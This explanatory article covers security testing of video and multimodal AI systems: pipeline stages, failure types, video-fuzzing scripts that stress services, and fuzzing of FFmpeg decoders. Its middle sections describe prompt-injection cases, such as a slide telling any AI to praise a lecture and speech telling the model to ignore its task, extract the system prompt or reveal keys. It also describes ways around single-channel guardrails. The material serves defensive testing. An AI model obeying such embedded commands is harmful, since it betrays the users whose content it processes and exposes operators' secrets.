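# Security testing of video and other multimodal AI systems, by modality and pipeline stage

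## How a multimodal system processes a file, and four ways it can fail

Security testing of a multimodal AI system means deliberately giving it hostile or unusual files to find out how it fails before an attacker does. A multimodal system takes in more than one kind of input, or modality, such as video, images, sound and text. Companies use such systems to summarise lectures and meetings, search security footage and screen what people upload.

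The language model that writes the answer is one of several programs in a multimodal system. Before it runs, ordinary software fetches the file, decompresses it, discards most of it and converts the rest into a format the model accepts. Afterwards, other software may check the answer or act on it. An attacker can target any of these programs, and faults in different programs can produce the same symptom, such as a summary that leaves out half the video.

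### From upload to frames

Suppose a user submits a ten-minute video and asks for a summary. The video is 1920 by 1080 pixels, runs at 30 frames per second, and has sound and subtitles. At 3 megabits per second, a modest rate for this resolution, the file is about 225 MB. The file goes through six pipeline stages.

| Stage | Software | What goes in | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fetching | Upload handler or download program | A file or a web address | Compressed bytes |
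| Decoding | Decoder | Compressed bytes | Pixels and sound samples |
| Selection and resizing | Frame sampler and scaler | Many large frames | Fewer, smaller frames |
| Extraction or encoding | Speech and text recognisers, or a neural encoder | Frames and sound | Text, or tokens |
| Generation | Language model | The user's question plus that text or those tokens | An answer, or a request to use a tool |
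| Output checks and actions | Guardrail (a filter for forbidden content), tool runner | The model's output | A released or blocked answer, or an action |

At the fetching stage, the service decides how much to accept. According to its Gemini documentation, Google accepts uploaded videos of up to 20 GB from paying customers and 2 GB from others. Users can also submit the address of a public YouTube video. Accepting addresses adds a risk, because the server makes the request from inside its own network. vLLM's *Security*, the security guide to a widely used open-source program for running models, warns that an address can point to an internal service that the user could not reach directly, or to an enormous file or a very slow server. The guide recommends allowing only listed domains and refusing to follow redirects. By default, vLLM also stops any download that passes 256 MB and, according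 to *Multimodal Inputs*, another of the project's guides, gives up on fetching a video after 30 seconds.

Decoding turns the compressed file into pixels and sound samples. Video compression stores an occasional complete frame and, for the frames in between, mainly the differences, so the decoder has to rebuild each picture. An uncompressed frame takes

width × height × 3 bytes,

with one byte each for red, green and blue. A 1920×1080 frame therefore takes 6,220,800 bytes, or about 6.2 MB. The example video has 18,000 frames, which come to about 112 GB, some 500 times the size of the file. That ratio varies a great deal. A video that barely changes from frame to frame compresses much further, yet decodes to the same size, so a limit on file size puts no firm limit on memory. Sound expands too, though less dramatically in ordinary files: vLLM stores each decoded sample in four bytes, so ten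 minutes of single-channel sound at 48,000 samples per second takes 115 MB.

Services avoid keeping 112 GB in memory for one summary by choosing frames while they decode. The video-loading code in vLLM keeps 32 frames by default, which take about 199 MB at full size, and it can count those frames against a memory budget before allocating space for them. vLLM also has an optional recovery mode for damaged files, which replaces an unreadable frame with the next readable one. With that mode on, damage to a file can change what the model receives without stopping the request.

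The number of frames selected varies widely between models. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video editing, sampled two frames per second for the open model Qwen3-VL, up to 2,048 frames, and one per second for OpenAI's GPT-5. It gave InternVL3.5 just 32 frames per video, each shrunk to 448×448 pixels. The example video would yield 1,200 frames for Qwen3-VL and 600 for GPT-5, while InternVL3.5's 32 frames would be about 19 seconds apart. Each of those 32 would have slightly under a tenth of the original frame's pixels, so InternVL3.5 would receive about 19 MB of the video's 112 GB of picture data, or one part in 5,800.

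### Two designs: text extraction and direct encoding

The system's design determines what happens to the surviving frames. In a text-extraction design, separate programs convert each part of the video into words. A speech recogniser writes a transcript, a text reader extracts on-screen writing, a captioning model describes selected frames, an object detector supplies labels, and another program copies the subtitles. The system then pastes the results into a prompt, often scene by scene, for a language model to summarise. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes a reference design largely of this kind, which transcribes the sound, samples frames, analyses them with image models and stores the extracted information as text.

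A direct-encoding design converts little of the file to text before the language model processes it. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form. A neural network, the encoder, turns each sampled frame into a grid of numerical features. A smaller network, the projector, converts these into tokens, the units of a language model's input and output. The system joins the visual tokens to the tokens of the user's question, and the language model processes them as one sequence. Qwen3-VL follows this pattern. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), a small network merges each 2×2 block of the encoder's features into one token, and a timestamp in ordinary text, such as "3.0 seconds", precedes each group of frames.

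For a tester, the most useful difference between the two designs is what can be inspected midway through processing. A text-extraction system produces a filled-in prompt that its developers can print and read. A hostile sentence in the subtitles appears there word for word, so a filter can search for it. With direct encoding, a sentence painted on a wall in the video reaches the model as visual tokens, so a filter that only scans text has nothing to scan until the model has answered. A weakness of text extraction is that each program processes only one channel. If the picture, speech and subtitles conflict, the language model has to reconcile them without having the video. Testers already have scripts that generate such videos.

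Many products mix the two. The AWS design also computes numerical representations of frames, and Google's newer models can use a transcript as well as frames. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a mode, announced in September 2026, in which the model requests the stretches of video, sound or transcript it needs to answer the question. Google reports that this cuts token use by up to 88%. Sampling at a fixed rate remains the default. In the newer mode, selection, encoding and generation form a loop, so the model can load different frames from the same file for different questions. To repeat a result in this mode, a tester has to keep the file, the question and the record of what the model loaded.

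The language model takes its input sequence and writes one token at a time until it produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. Some interfaces let a user request several answers at once, which increases the work in proportion. vLLM allows up to 16,384 answers per request by default, but the project suggests a limit such as 64 or 128 for public services. A guardrail may then check the text. If the model has tools, its output can also start an action. For example, vLLM offers a demonstration tool, which operators must enable, that runs model-written code inside a container, an isolated software environment. The vLLM project warns that this code may reach internal services because the container has no network isolation by default, and that hostile input can influence what code the model writes.

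### The token budget

Memory is the first reason to discard data. The second is that a language model accepts only a limited number of tokens at a time. Cao and colleagues write the constraint as

N·P + L ≤ B,

where N is the number of frames, P the number of tokens per frame, L the number of text tokens and B the model's limit. At its higher resolution setting, Google's Gemini uses 258 tokens per frame. All 18,000 frames of the example video would need more than 4.6 million tokens, and the models in question accept about a million. At the default of one frame per second, the 600 frames need 154,800. Sound adds another 32 tokens per second, and with metadata the total comes to roughly 300 tokens for each second of video, or 180,000 for ten minutes. A million tokens then last for a little under an hour. The lower setting uses 66 tokens per frame and about 100 per second overall, which stretches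 the limit to nearly three hours.

Some systems use far fewer tokens than the model can take, to save time and money. *From Overhead to Memory* (2026) sampled video for Qwen3-VL at two frames per second, up to 768 frames, and encoded each pair of frames as at most 196 tokens. The maximum is therefore 384 × 196 = 75,264 visual tokens, under a third of the model's limit of 262,144. A video reaches the frame limit first, after 6 minutes and 24 seconds, so a sampler that spreads 768 frames evenly over the ten-minute example has to widen the gap between them from half a second to about 0.8 seconds.

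L covers more than the user's question. In *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, a survey of video models, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that the same limited space also holds earlier dialogue and the answer. Timestamps use some of it too. When the experiments in *From Overhead to Memory* compressed the input to an eighth of its tokens, timestamps made up between 41% and 66% of the tokens that remained, depending on the benchmark. A system that only extracts text has no visual tokens, so N·P is zero and everything counts toward L. A very long subtitle track can then leave too little room for the transcript or the question.

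To fit the budget, a developer can lower N or P. Lowering N widens the gaps between sampled frames. In Cao and colleagues' example, a system takes 16 evenly spaced frames from a two-minute video. The frames are 8 seconds apart, so a 4-second clip can fall entirely between two of them. Wu and colleagues write, "No encoder can recover an event from an unsampled frame." Lowering P removes detail within each frame. Shrinking a 14×14 grid of tokens to 7×7 leaves 49 of 196 tokens and is likely to lose detail in small objects near the edge. Some models go much further, and one in the survey keeps as few as two tokens per frame.

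The two formulas depend on different properties of a file. If a service samples one frame per second, raising the source video from 30 to 120 frames per second doesn't change the token count but can greatly increase decoding work. Larger frames use more memory during decoding but may not add tokens, because the scaler shrinks every frame to a standard size. A longer video can increase both the token count and the decoding load. A tester who wants to know which limit is reached first should therefore change one property at a time.

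### Four kinds of failure

Model confusion means that the model misses, misreads or wrongly weighs part of its input, without any instruction from the attacker. The 4-second clip that falls between two sampled frames is a simple case. Cao and colleagues have measured how often models omit such material. Confusion usually arises when evidence disappears during selection and resizing, loses detail during extraction or encoding, or gets too little weight during generation.

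Prompt injection is text, speech or pixels in the material being processed that the model follows as an instruction. For example, a lecture slide might contain an instruction for any AI to describe the lecture as award-winning, which the model then does in its summary. The instruction enters through extraction or encoding and takes effect at generation. It can do the most damage at the last stage, if the model has tools. Injection is possible because the user's request and the attacker's material end up in one sequence, and only the model's training keeps it from following the attacker's instructions as if they were the user's.

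Confusion and injection can produce the same wrong answer. If the subtitles under a street fight read "a cooking lesson" and the model reports a cooking lesson, this is confusion, because the subtitles are a false statement rather than a command. If the subtitles contain a command to report a cooking lesson and the model follows it, this is injection. When the cause is unclear, a tester can make a second file with a command to report a chess match, and a third that only mentions chess in the same place. If the model reports chess for the second file but not the third, that is good evidence that it is following the command. The distinction matters because different failures need different fixes; sampling more frames may fix an omission, but it will not stop a model from following a command in a subtitle.

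Resource exhaustion happens when an input uses so much memory, disk space, computing time or money that the service slows or stops. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3404* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a 25 MB sound file that expanded to about 14.9 GB when vLLM decoded it. vLLM had checked the compressed size but had not limited the decoded size. It now limits both the duration and the number of bytes of decoded sound. This kind of failure usually happens during fetching or decoding, but it can also happen during generation. In *VIDDoS*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) made models write very long answers to yes-or-no questions by placing a specially computed patch in the video, which lowered the probability of the end token. They capped every answer at 512 tokens, which also limited the computation a single request could use in their tests.

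An unexpected error is a crash, hang, leak or memory corruption caused by input that the programmers did not foresee. Decoders are the typical place for these errors because they parse complicated formats from untrusted sources, but any stage that parses input can fail this way. For example, vLLM lets operators accept embeddings (numerical features the user has computed in advance) in place of an image or video. vLLM warns that an embedding of the wrong shape may crash the program and that operators should enable the feature only for trusted users.

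Exhaustion is one possible cause of a crash. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-34755* describes a flaw in vLLM where a request with too many separate frames made the server run out of memory and crash, which counts as exhaustion. The badly shaped embedding can also crash vLLM, but it uses hardly any memory and counts as an unexpected error. Exhaustion can also occur without a crash, as when long answers keep a processor busy and other users have to wait. To tell the causes apart, testers record memory and processor use up to the failure, then rerun the file on a machine with more memory. If the request then finishes, exhaustion is the likelier explanation.

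Some cases fit two categories. A false sample rate in a sound file's header can make a long recording look short and let it past a duration limit. The false header is a malformed input, but the case belongs with exhaustion because the memory used by the decoded sound stops the service. vLLM addresses this by limiting the decoded bytes directly, regardless of the header.

### What the attacker can see and control

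In a white-box test, the tester has the model's weights or the system's code, while in a black-box test the tester has only the inputs and outputs. Tang and colleagues ran a white-box test. They used the weights to calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the model's next tokens, and adjusted their patch to match. The patch also worked on videos they had not used to make it. An attacker would therefore need the weights to make the patch, but during the attack would need only a way to get it into the picture. Anyone can download the weights of Qwen3-VL, one of the models attacked in the study. If a model's weights are private, the attacker would have to steal them or hope that a patch made on another model works on it.

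Cao and colleagues assumed an attacker with far less access, who knows neither the model's weights nor its sampling rate and cannot refine the attack by trying it repeatedly. The attacker has only general knowledge of how video models discard data. To explain why the attack worked, the researchers needed more access than the attacker had. They ran one model's encoder on its own and found that it recognised harmful videos much more reliably than the complete model did. Someone testing a closed service from outside could observe the omission but could not make that comparison.

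Access can also be partial. Google's newer mode returns a list of the segments and transcripts that the model requested, which gives an outside tester a partial view of the selection stage. Knowing the sampling interval is also a kind of access, because it lets an attacker choose a clip short enough to fit between sampled frames. An attacker who guesses the interval wrongly may fail completely. A 4-second clip can fall between frames sampled 8 seconds apart, but a service that samples once a second would capture about four frames of it.

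A success rate therefore means little unless we know what access the attacker had. A patch that works nine times in ten for an attacker who has the model's weights may work always or never for one who doesn't. It also matters what the attacker can submit. The crash from a badly shaped embedding is a minor bug if only the operator's staff can send embeddings, but a serious one if the public can. In many injection attacks, the attacker controls only the video, and an unsuspecting user asks the question.

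Vulnerability reports record such assumptions in a standard code beside the severity score. The OSV entry on the expanding sound file scores the flaw 6.5 out of 10, and its code indicates that an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, needs only low-level privileges and does not need anyone else to act.

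## Testing a whole video service with specially made files

A tester with no access to a service's code or weights can still learn a good deal by uploading videos built to break it. The clearest account of this approach comes from Patrick Double, a security engineer at the testing company Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity. Double presented it in February 2026 at Wild West Hackin' Fest, a security conference in Denver, and published the fullest written version in May. In *Attacking AI Video Processing* (2026), Double considers what developers probably assumed about each kind of data their service extracts from a video, and supplies small Python programs that generate videos violating those assumptions.

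The tester first makes a video that the service will accept, then increases one setting at a time, such as the number of scenes, "until the video processor stops operating properly". Four scripts carry out most of these steps.

| Script | What it changes | Assumption it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| text-to-video.py | Words on screen, in speech and in subtitles | All three describe the same thing |
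| video-high-scene-rate.py | Number of scenes, frame rate, width and height | A small file holds a modest number of ordinary frames |
| mp4_datetime_fuzzer.py | Times stored inside an MP4 file | Times are plausible and in order |
| scatter_bytes.py | Bytes at scattered positions | The file arrived undamaged |

Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity's *video-fuzzing* code repository also has a program that turns text into images for testing text recognition, and another that generates filler text of a chosen size.

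### Making a file the service accepts

Double assumes a text-extraction design. His sample prompt starts with the video's title, then lists each scene's start and end times, transcript, subtitles, caption, objects and any text read from the screen. Amazon has published similar designs, two of which HKU SPACE AI Hub has reposted. *Power video semantic search with Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings* describes a system in which FFmpeg finds the scene changes, separate branches transcribe the speech and look for celebrities, a model captions each segment, and a final program merges the results. *Unlocking video insights at scale with Amazon Bedrock multimodal models* describes a workflow that processes shots in parallel batches of ten, so a video with 50,000 shots would produce 5,000 batches.

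Other services work differently, so a test that suits one may be pointless on another. By default, Google's Gemini takes one frame per second, however many scenes the video has. According to AWS's Chinese documentation page *影片* ("Video"), Amazon's Bedrock Data Automation accepts only one audio track per video and doesn't support subtitle files. It does read text that appears in the picture. If a tester sent it a video with a hostile subtitle file, a clean summary would not show how the model handles hostile text.

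Double's scripts allow for some of these differences. Some services reject videos without sound, so text-to-video.py adds quiet white noise when the tester hasn't asked for speech. Others require a minimum length, and some speech recognisers work better when the speech stops before the video ends, so the tester can set the duration. The container, the file format that holds the picture, sound and subtitles together (such as MP4 or MKV), also matters. MKV can hold several audio and subtitle tracks, so a tester can use it to check whether the service reads the first track, all of them or some mixture. A file with six-channel surround sound can show whether the service mixes the channels into one or pays to transcribe each separately.

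### Conflicting words and very long subtitles

The first script puts text on the screen, speaks it aloud and adds it as subtitles. The tester can supply different words for each, but the subtitles copy the spoken text unless the tester sets them separately. If the tester changes only the speech, the subtitles change too, and both contradict the on-screen text.

To test for confusion, a tester might put a cake recipe on the screen, a football report in the speech and a weather forecast in the subtitles, then ask for a summary. If the summary covers only football, the service may favour speech, or the model may favour football as a topic. Making three files that rotate the topics through the channels distinguishes between these explanations. Each file needs several runs because a model's answer can vary. Researchers have measured how particular models respond to such contradictions, and Double's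 contribution is a quick way to make the videos.

The same script can find gaps in a guardrail. Double asks whether a filter that approves the picture will also check the speech, and whether developers have left one component unfiltered because they expect another to catch the problem. A tester could answer most of this with four files, one harmless throughout and three with forbidden content in only one channel each. If the service blocks the forbidden subtitle but summarises the forbidden speech, its filter probably doesn't cover the transcript. The harmless file shows whether the service blocks everything the script produces.

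Double's example tests for prompt injection by combining an on-screen request for a cake recipe with a spoken command to ignore the cake and explain something dangerous. Double also wants to know whether an injected instruction can extract the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), access keys or other customers' data. A model can reveal these only if the service has put them in its prompt or given it a tool that can fetch them, so a failed attempt may just mean there was nothing to find. He adds that a picture might lead the captioning model to write an instruction into its caption. A filter that searched only the subtitles, transcript and on-screen text would miss that instruction.

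Common text formats for subtitles don't limit the number of characters, so a small file can fill the token budget of a service that copies subtitles straight into its prompt. To test this, a tester can put one distinctive fact at the start of the subtitles and another at the end, then keep doubling the filler between them until the model can no longer report one of the facts. The missing fact indicates which end the service cuts off or the model fails to use. The worst outcome is that the service drops the developer's instructions or the user's question and keeps the attacker's text. Limiting the characters taken from each scene and reserving space for the instructions and question would prevent this.

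### Fifty thousand scenes in under 700 MB

The second script builds a slide show in which each scene holds a solid colour, random noise or an image from a list for a chosen number of frames. At the default 30 frames per second, 300 frames with 30 per scene make a ten-second video with ten scenes. The codec, the method of compression, needs very little space to store a repeated picture. Double reports that the script can fit 50,000 scene changes into a file of under 700 MB, or about 14,000 bytes per scene.

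Suppose a service keeps one uncompressed frame from each scene so that other programs can caption it, find objects and read text. If the video is 1920 by 1080 pixels, the frames take

50,000 × 6,220,800 bytes ≈ 311 GB,

some 444 times the size of the file. A limit of 2 GB per upload, which sounds strict for video, would let this file through with room to spare. Double doesn't state the resolution of the 50,000-scene video. At 1280×1080, the size in his example commands, the total would still be about 207 GB.

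Whether a real service would need that much space depends on what it keeps. A service that extracts the text from each frame and then discards it needs only a few megabytes at a time. One that saves frames as compressed images needs an amount in between. PySceneDetect, an open-source scene detector, has a command that saves three JPEG images per scene by default, according to its *scenedetect 🎬 Command*. That would make 150,000 files for this video. If the scenes are solid colours, the JPEGs will be small for the same reason the video is. Noise would fill the disk faster, but it would also make the upload larger. Uncompressed frames take the same space whatever they show, so a service that saves them is the easiest target.

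The scene detector also limits the attack. PySceneDetect's content detector scores the change in hue, saturation and brightness between successive frames on a scale from 0 to 255, and starts a new scene when the score passes 27. A switch from red to orange changes mainly the hue, so its score may not pass 27. The program also merges scenes shorter than a minimum length, 0.6 seconds by default, with their neighbours. At that length, a video with 50,000 scenes would last 8 hours and 20 minutes.

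A limit on duration therefore helps more than a limit on file size, but it may not be enough. TwelveLabs, which sells video-analysis models, accepts videos of up to two hours and 2 GB for its Pegasus model. A two-hour video can contain 12,000 scenes of 0.6 seconds each. If a service with the same limits kept one 1080p frame per scene, it would need about 75 GB.

A minimum measured in frames is even weaker, because it gets shorter as the frame rate rises. awkrail, a user of PySceneDetect 0.6.5, reported that the Python interface to one of its detectors has a default minimum of 15 frames, whereas the command line uses 0.6 seconds. At 30 frames per second, 15 frames last 0.5 seconds, which is close to the command-line default. At 200 frames per second, a rate that Double suggests trying, they last only 0.075 seconds, so all 50,000 scenes fit into 62.5 minutes, well within a two-hour limit.

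Very frequent scenes also lengthen the prompt. The script can attach a label of up to 255 characters to each scene as a subtitle. If all 50,000 labels are full, they total 12.75 million characters, or roughly 3.2 million tokens at four characters per token. That is about three times the limit of a model that accepts a million tokens, before the service adds captions or transcripts.

A tester who can read the server's memory use can detect the problem without crashing the server. Videos with 100, 200, 400 and 800 scenes are enough to show how memory use changes with the number of scenes. If memory rises by about 6.2 MB for each extra 1080p scene, the service is almost certainly keeping an uncompressed frame from each one. If memory stays flat while processing time rises, the service is probably discarding frames as it goes. A tester outside the service sees only response times and error messages,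 so they may have to use many more scenes and still learn less.

Double promises mitigations in his introduction but gives none. The arithmetic suggests several. A service can cap the number of scenes and the total decoded bytes it holds, set a minimum scene length in seconds, and release each frame once it has extracted what it needs. It has to enforce the memory limit during decoding, because memory may run out before decoding finishes.

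### Frame size, shape and rate

Resource use grows in proportion to the number of pixels, although Double writes that larger dimensions typically have an exponential effect. Doubling a frame's width doubles the memory it needs uncompressed, and doubling both width and height quadruples it. Double also labels 8192×4320 as 4K, but it is an 8K size. One such frame takes about 106 MB, 17 times as much as a 1080p frame, while a 4K frame of 3840×2160 takes about 25 MB. Because growth is proportional, a tester can measure two or three modest sizes and estimate where memory will run out. If it were exponential, a small increase in width could suddenly overwhelm a server.

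The extra load may fall only on the decoder and scaler. For example, AWS resizes every video for its Amazon Nova models to 672×672 pixels.

Double suggests testing with a video 16,384 pixels wide and 2 pixels high, and speculates that it might send an object detector into an infinite loop. Memory is unlikely to be a problem, since each frame takes less than 100 KB, but resizing is more likely to cause trouble. A scaler that reduces the width to 1,280 pixels and keeps the proportions will calculate a height of 0.16 pixels, which rounds to zero, and a later program may not handle an image with no height. A service that enforces a minimum size will reject the file; TwelveLabs, for example, requires at least 360×360 pixels. The tester should then try sizes just inside the permitted range and check that the service applies its limits before it starts decoding.

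Frame rate matters most when software samples video by frame count rather than by time. A service that analyses every tenth frame processes three frames for each second of a 30-frame-per-second video and twenty for each second of a 200-frame-per-second video. Captioning and text recognition then need nearly seven times as much computation for a video of the same length. Sampling by time avoids that increase, but the service still has to decode the extra frames.

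### False times and damaged bytes

Software uses the timestamps stored in a video to decide when each frame appears and to keep picture and sound in sync, and it generally expects them to run in order without gaps. The third script overwrites timestamps in MP4 files, which store their information in labelled blocks called atoms. The tester chooses which atoms to alter and whether to use random or extreme values. Ordinary video editors won't make these changes because they try to produce valid files.

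Three of the six atom types that the script can target are headers, which record when someone created or modified the movie or one of its tracks. A false date should have little effect on playback, though it might cause errors in software that sorts or deletes files by date. The time-to-sample table is a more promising target because it sets how long each frame lasts. In a file that counts 30,000 units per second, the largest value that fits in 32 bits would make a single frame last almost 40 hours. A sampler that used this duration without checking it and took one frame per second would calculate that it needed about 143,000 frames, and might run out of memory before detecting that they didn't exist.

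The fourth script overwrites bytes anywhere in any file. Double compares the result to a recording of broadcast television, where bad weather can damage the signal and the receiver cannot request a retransmission. In his example, the script makes 100 changes of 768 bytes each, at least 8,192 bytes apart, for a total of 76,800 bytes, or about 0.03% of a 225 MB file.

Random damage to the picture data may spoil a few frames, while damage to the index at the start or end of an MP4 file may make the whole video unreadable. A prompt, clear rejection is a good result. A hang or crash is an unexpected error, and a confident summary of a badly damaged video is worth checking because a recovery mode like vLLM's may have replaced frames. Random damage is an easy first test of error handling, but finding memory bugs in a decoder such as FFmpeg usually requires fuzzing the decoder directly.

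### Reproducing a failure

By default, the timestamp script makes 100 altered copies of a video. If one of them crashes the service, the developers will need to know exactly what was in it, so the script provides a seed, a SHA-256 hash and a change log. The seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random choices, so running the same script with the same source video, options and seed should make the same changes again. The hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. If two people's copies have the same hash, they can be confident that the files are identical. The change log is a table of the fields the script altered in each file.

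With the log, a tester can work out which change caused the failure. If the failing file contains 40 altered times, the tester makes one file with the first 20 changes and another with the rest, sends both, and keeps halving whichever set still causes the failure. If a single change is responsible, five or six rounds will find it. If neither half causes the failure, the crash may need two changes together, or it may have had nothing to do with the file. Resending the original altered copy to a freshly started service helps to tell which.

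The repository lists no seed, log or hash option for the other three scripts. Two of them make random choices, so running the same command again may produce a different file. Even the conflicting-text videos can change when the tester updates the encoder or the speech program. The simplest remedy is to save every test video and calculate its hash separately. For scattered damage, the tester can also recover the log by comparing the damaged file with the original byte by byte, which shows every position where the contents changed because the script overwrites bytes without inserting or deleting any.

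### No published failure rates

Double's posts describe tools and plausible ways for a service to fail, but they don't name a service that failed or give the number he tested. The same is true of Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity's two articles, *Attacking AI Video Processing* and *Attacking AI Video Processing Tools*. The abstract of the talk, in Wild West Hackin' Fest's *Attacking AI Video Processing* (2026), lists planned demonstrations of the tools but gives no measurements. After the conference, Double wrote in *Wild West Hackin' Fest 2026* that he would link to a recording when one was available. The posts on his site up to June 2026 include no later results from these tools.

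In Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity's interview *Behind the Hype*, Double says he is more likely to find vulnerabilities when a product uses AI for part of its functionality. He attributes this to immature code and weak validation around the calls to AI services. His account is useful because he tests such products, but it concerns web applications in general and includes no counts. Developers can't use it to estimate how often the timestamp script, for example, finds a fault in a video service.

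University of Washington researchers inserted a photograph into videos at regular, widely spaced intervals and submitted the videos to Google's Cloud Video Intelligence service (University of Washington, 2017). When they inserted a picture of a car into a video about animals, the service returned labels suggesting that the video was about an Audi. The result is weak evidence about Google's current models, but the report identifies the service, the change to the video and the wrong answer, so another tester could have repeated the test and Google could have checked whether a fix worked.

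## Fuzzing and code review of media decoders

Researchers have documented flaws in decoders far more precisely than failures of whole video services. A good report names the faulty function, the affected versions and the change that fixes the flaw, and its author usually has a file that triggers it. Many reports concern FFmpeg, a set of open-source programs and libraries for reading, converting and writing media. Nearly every major service that handles video relies on FFmpeg, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Some services run it directly, and others use a package that bundles it.

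A guardrail can't block a file that corrupts memory while FFmpeg is decoding it, because there are no frames or text to check yet. The attacker also chooses the codec, because a video file declares which one it needs. A default build of FFmpeg has decoders for hundreds of codecs, so a service that expects phone videos may also decode obscure editing formats. FFmpeg has roughly 1.5 million lines of C, according to *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg* by the security company depthfirst, and C doesn't check whether a write stays inside the memory reserved for it. The formats are complicated too. Vasquez (2023) points out in *The Most Dangerous Codec* that the H.264 standard alone takes more than 800 pages to describe decoding.

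### How fuzzing works

Fuzzing tests the decoder alone, which is much faster than uploading damaged videos to the whole service one at a time. A developer writes a small program, called the fuzz target, that passes a string of bytes to one decoder. A fuzzing engine such as libFuzzer then calls the target repeatedly, often hundreds or thousands of times a second. The engine starts from a few sample files, alters them at random, and records which parts of the decoder's code each altered file causes to run. If a file reaches new code, the engine keeps it and alters it further. A fuzzer can therefore reach code deep in the decoder without a description of the file format.

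The fuzzer also needs a test oracle, a rule for recognising a failure. Checking only for crashes is a poor oracle because many memory errors don't cause them. *PixelSmash* (2026), a vulnerability report from the security company JFrog, describes one such error. Two media servers, Jellyfin and Emby, processed a malicious video and exited normally, with no error message, although FFmpeg had written 640 bytes past the end of a buffer.

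AddressSanitizer is a compiler feature that exposes such errors by putting forbidden zones around blocks of memory and checking each read and write. When the program touches a forbidden zone, AddressSanitizer stops it and prints the line of code and the size of the access. JFrog's build of FFmpeg with AddressSanitizer reported the 640-byte write that had gone undetected in the ordinary builds. A companion tool catches arithmetic errors, such as a sum too large for its variable, and FFmpeg's instructions call for building its fuzz target with both tools.

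By January 2014, Google had been fuzzing FFmpeg continuously for two years. Jurczyk and Coldwind's *FFmpeg and a thousand fixes* (2014), a post by two Google engineers, describes the work, which led to about a thousand fixes, as its title indicates. Google now runs OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes FFmpeg and many other open-source projects.

### A slice number that also meant "no owner"

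In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a language model, had found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg's H.264 decoder. H.264 divides each frame into macroblocks of 16×16 pixels, which it groups into slices. After FFmpeg decodes a macroblock, a filter smooths its edges. The filter sometimes needs pixels from the neighbouring macroblock, but only if both are in the same slice. FFmpeg therefore keeps a table of the slice number for each macroblock position, including some padding positions outside the picture.

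Each table entry has 16 bits, so it can hold a number from 0 to 65,535. Before decoding a frame, FFmpeg fills the table with 65,535 to mean that no slice owns the position yet. The slice counter has 32 bits and had no upper limit. Ordinary frames contain a handful of slices, so the counter never comes near 65,535. In a frame with 65,536 slices, however, one slice gets that number, and the decoder goes wrong as follows:

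1. It decodes a macroblock in slice 65,535, at the edge of the picture.
2. It looks up the neighbouring position, which is outside the picture, and finds 65,535, meaning "no owner".
3. It compares that value with the current slice number. They match, so it treats the neighbour as a real macroblock in the same slice.
4. It writes outside the memory reserved for the frame, and the program crashes.

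The double meaning dates from 2003, when developers added the H.264 decoder, but it became a vulnerability only when they reorganised the code in 2010. According to AI CERTs, a training company, FFmpeg's maintainers accepted a short patch from Carlini that rejects any slice number of 65,534 or more.

Anthropic's researchers put FFmpeg and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. To spread the search, they first had it rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, then assigned different files to different runs. In a typical run, the model read code, identified a possible flaw, and ran the program to check it. The researchers used AddressSanitizer to determine whether bugs were real and had not yet encountered a false positive in FFmpeg.

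Several hundred runs over FFmpeg cost about $10,000 in total and also found other flaws in the H.264, H.265 and AV1 code, among others. Counting only the successful run would understate the cost of the search. In a similar search of the operating system OpenBSD, the run that found the most serious bug cost less than $50, but the researchers paid for about a thousand runs because they couldn't know which would succeed.

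Carlini and colleagues don't consider the H.264 flaw critical. It lets an attacker write a few bytes out of bounds, and they think it would be hard to use that to take control of the machine.

### Why random changes rarely reach slice 65,535

The feedback that guides a fuzzer helps little here. The decoder runs the same code for the 40,000th slice as for the fourth, so adding slices to a file doesn't register as progress. libFuzzer counts repetitions only roughly and treats all counts of 128 or more alike. *Detecting a 21-Year-Old FFmpeg Vulnerability Using LLM-Augmented Datalog Analysis* (Rawat, 2026) adds that every slice header has to pass the decoder's checks and that the last slice has to fall beside an unowned position.

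File size is another obstacle. The example command in FFmpeg's instructions limits each input to 100,000 bytes, which leaves about 1.5 bytes for each of 65,536 slices, but in a raw H.264 stream the marker before each slice alone takes three bytes. OSS-Fuzz may use a different limit, but fuzzers generally favour small files because they are faster to process.

The picture also has to be large. If each slice holds one macroblock and none overlap, the frame needs

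65,536 × 16 × 16 = 16,777,216 pixels,

which is exactly 4096×4096. Niedermayer (2019), in *tools/target_dec_fuzzer*, a patch to FFmpeg's fuzz target, set 4096×4096 as its maximum number of pixels per frame, to avoid uninteresting timeouts. A well-formed file that triggered the bug would therefore have been right at the limit. A malformed file might manage with a smaller picture by sending the same macroblocks repeatedly, so the limit may not have been what hid the flaw.

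A size limit in the fuzz target hid a bug in dav1d, a decoder for AV1 video. Galloway (2024), a Google security engineer, noticed that the target refused frames larger than 4096×4096, although dav1d itself had no default limit on 64-bit computers. When Galloway removed the restriction and ran the decoder with several threads, the fuzzer found a calculation that overflowed a 32-bit number and led to a write outside the buffer. OSS-Fuzz had missed the bug because it gives each target only 2.5 GB of memory, and very large frames need more. A test team whose machines have more memory can run the same target without the size limit, at least occasionally.

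### PixelSmash

JFrog found PixelSmash (CVE-2026-8461) in FFmpeg's decoder for MagicYUV, a video editing codec. MagicYUV can store colour at half the vertical resolution of brightness. FFmpeg reserves memory for the colour rows based on the frame's height, but the decoder calculates where each slice begins from a slice height it reads from the file. If the slice height is odd, the decoder rounds up when halving it. In JFrog's example, the buffer has rows 0 to 15 but the second slice starts at row 16, so the decoder copies 640 bytes from the file into the memory after the buffer.

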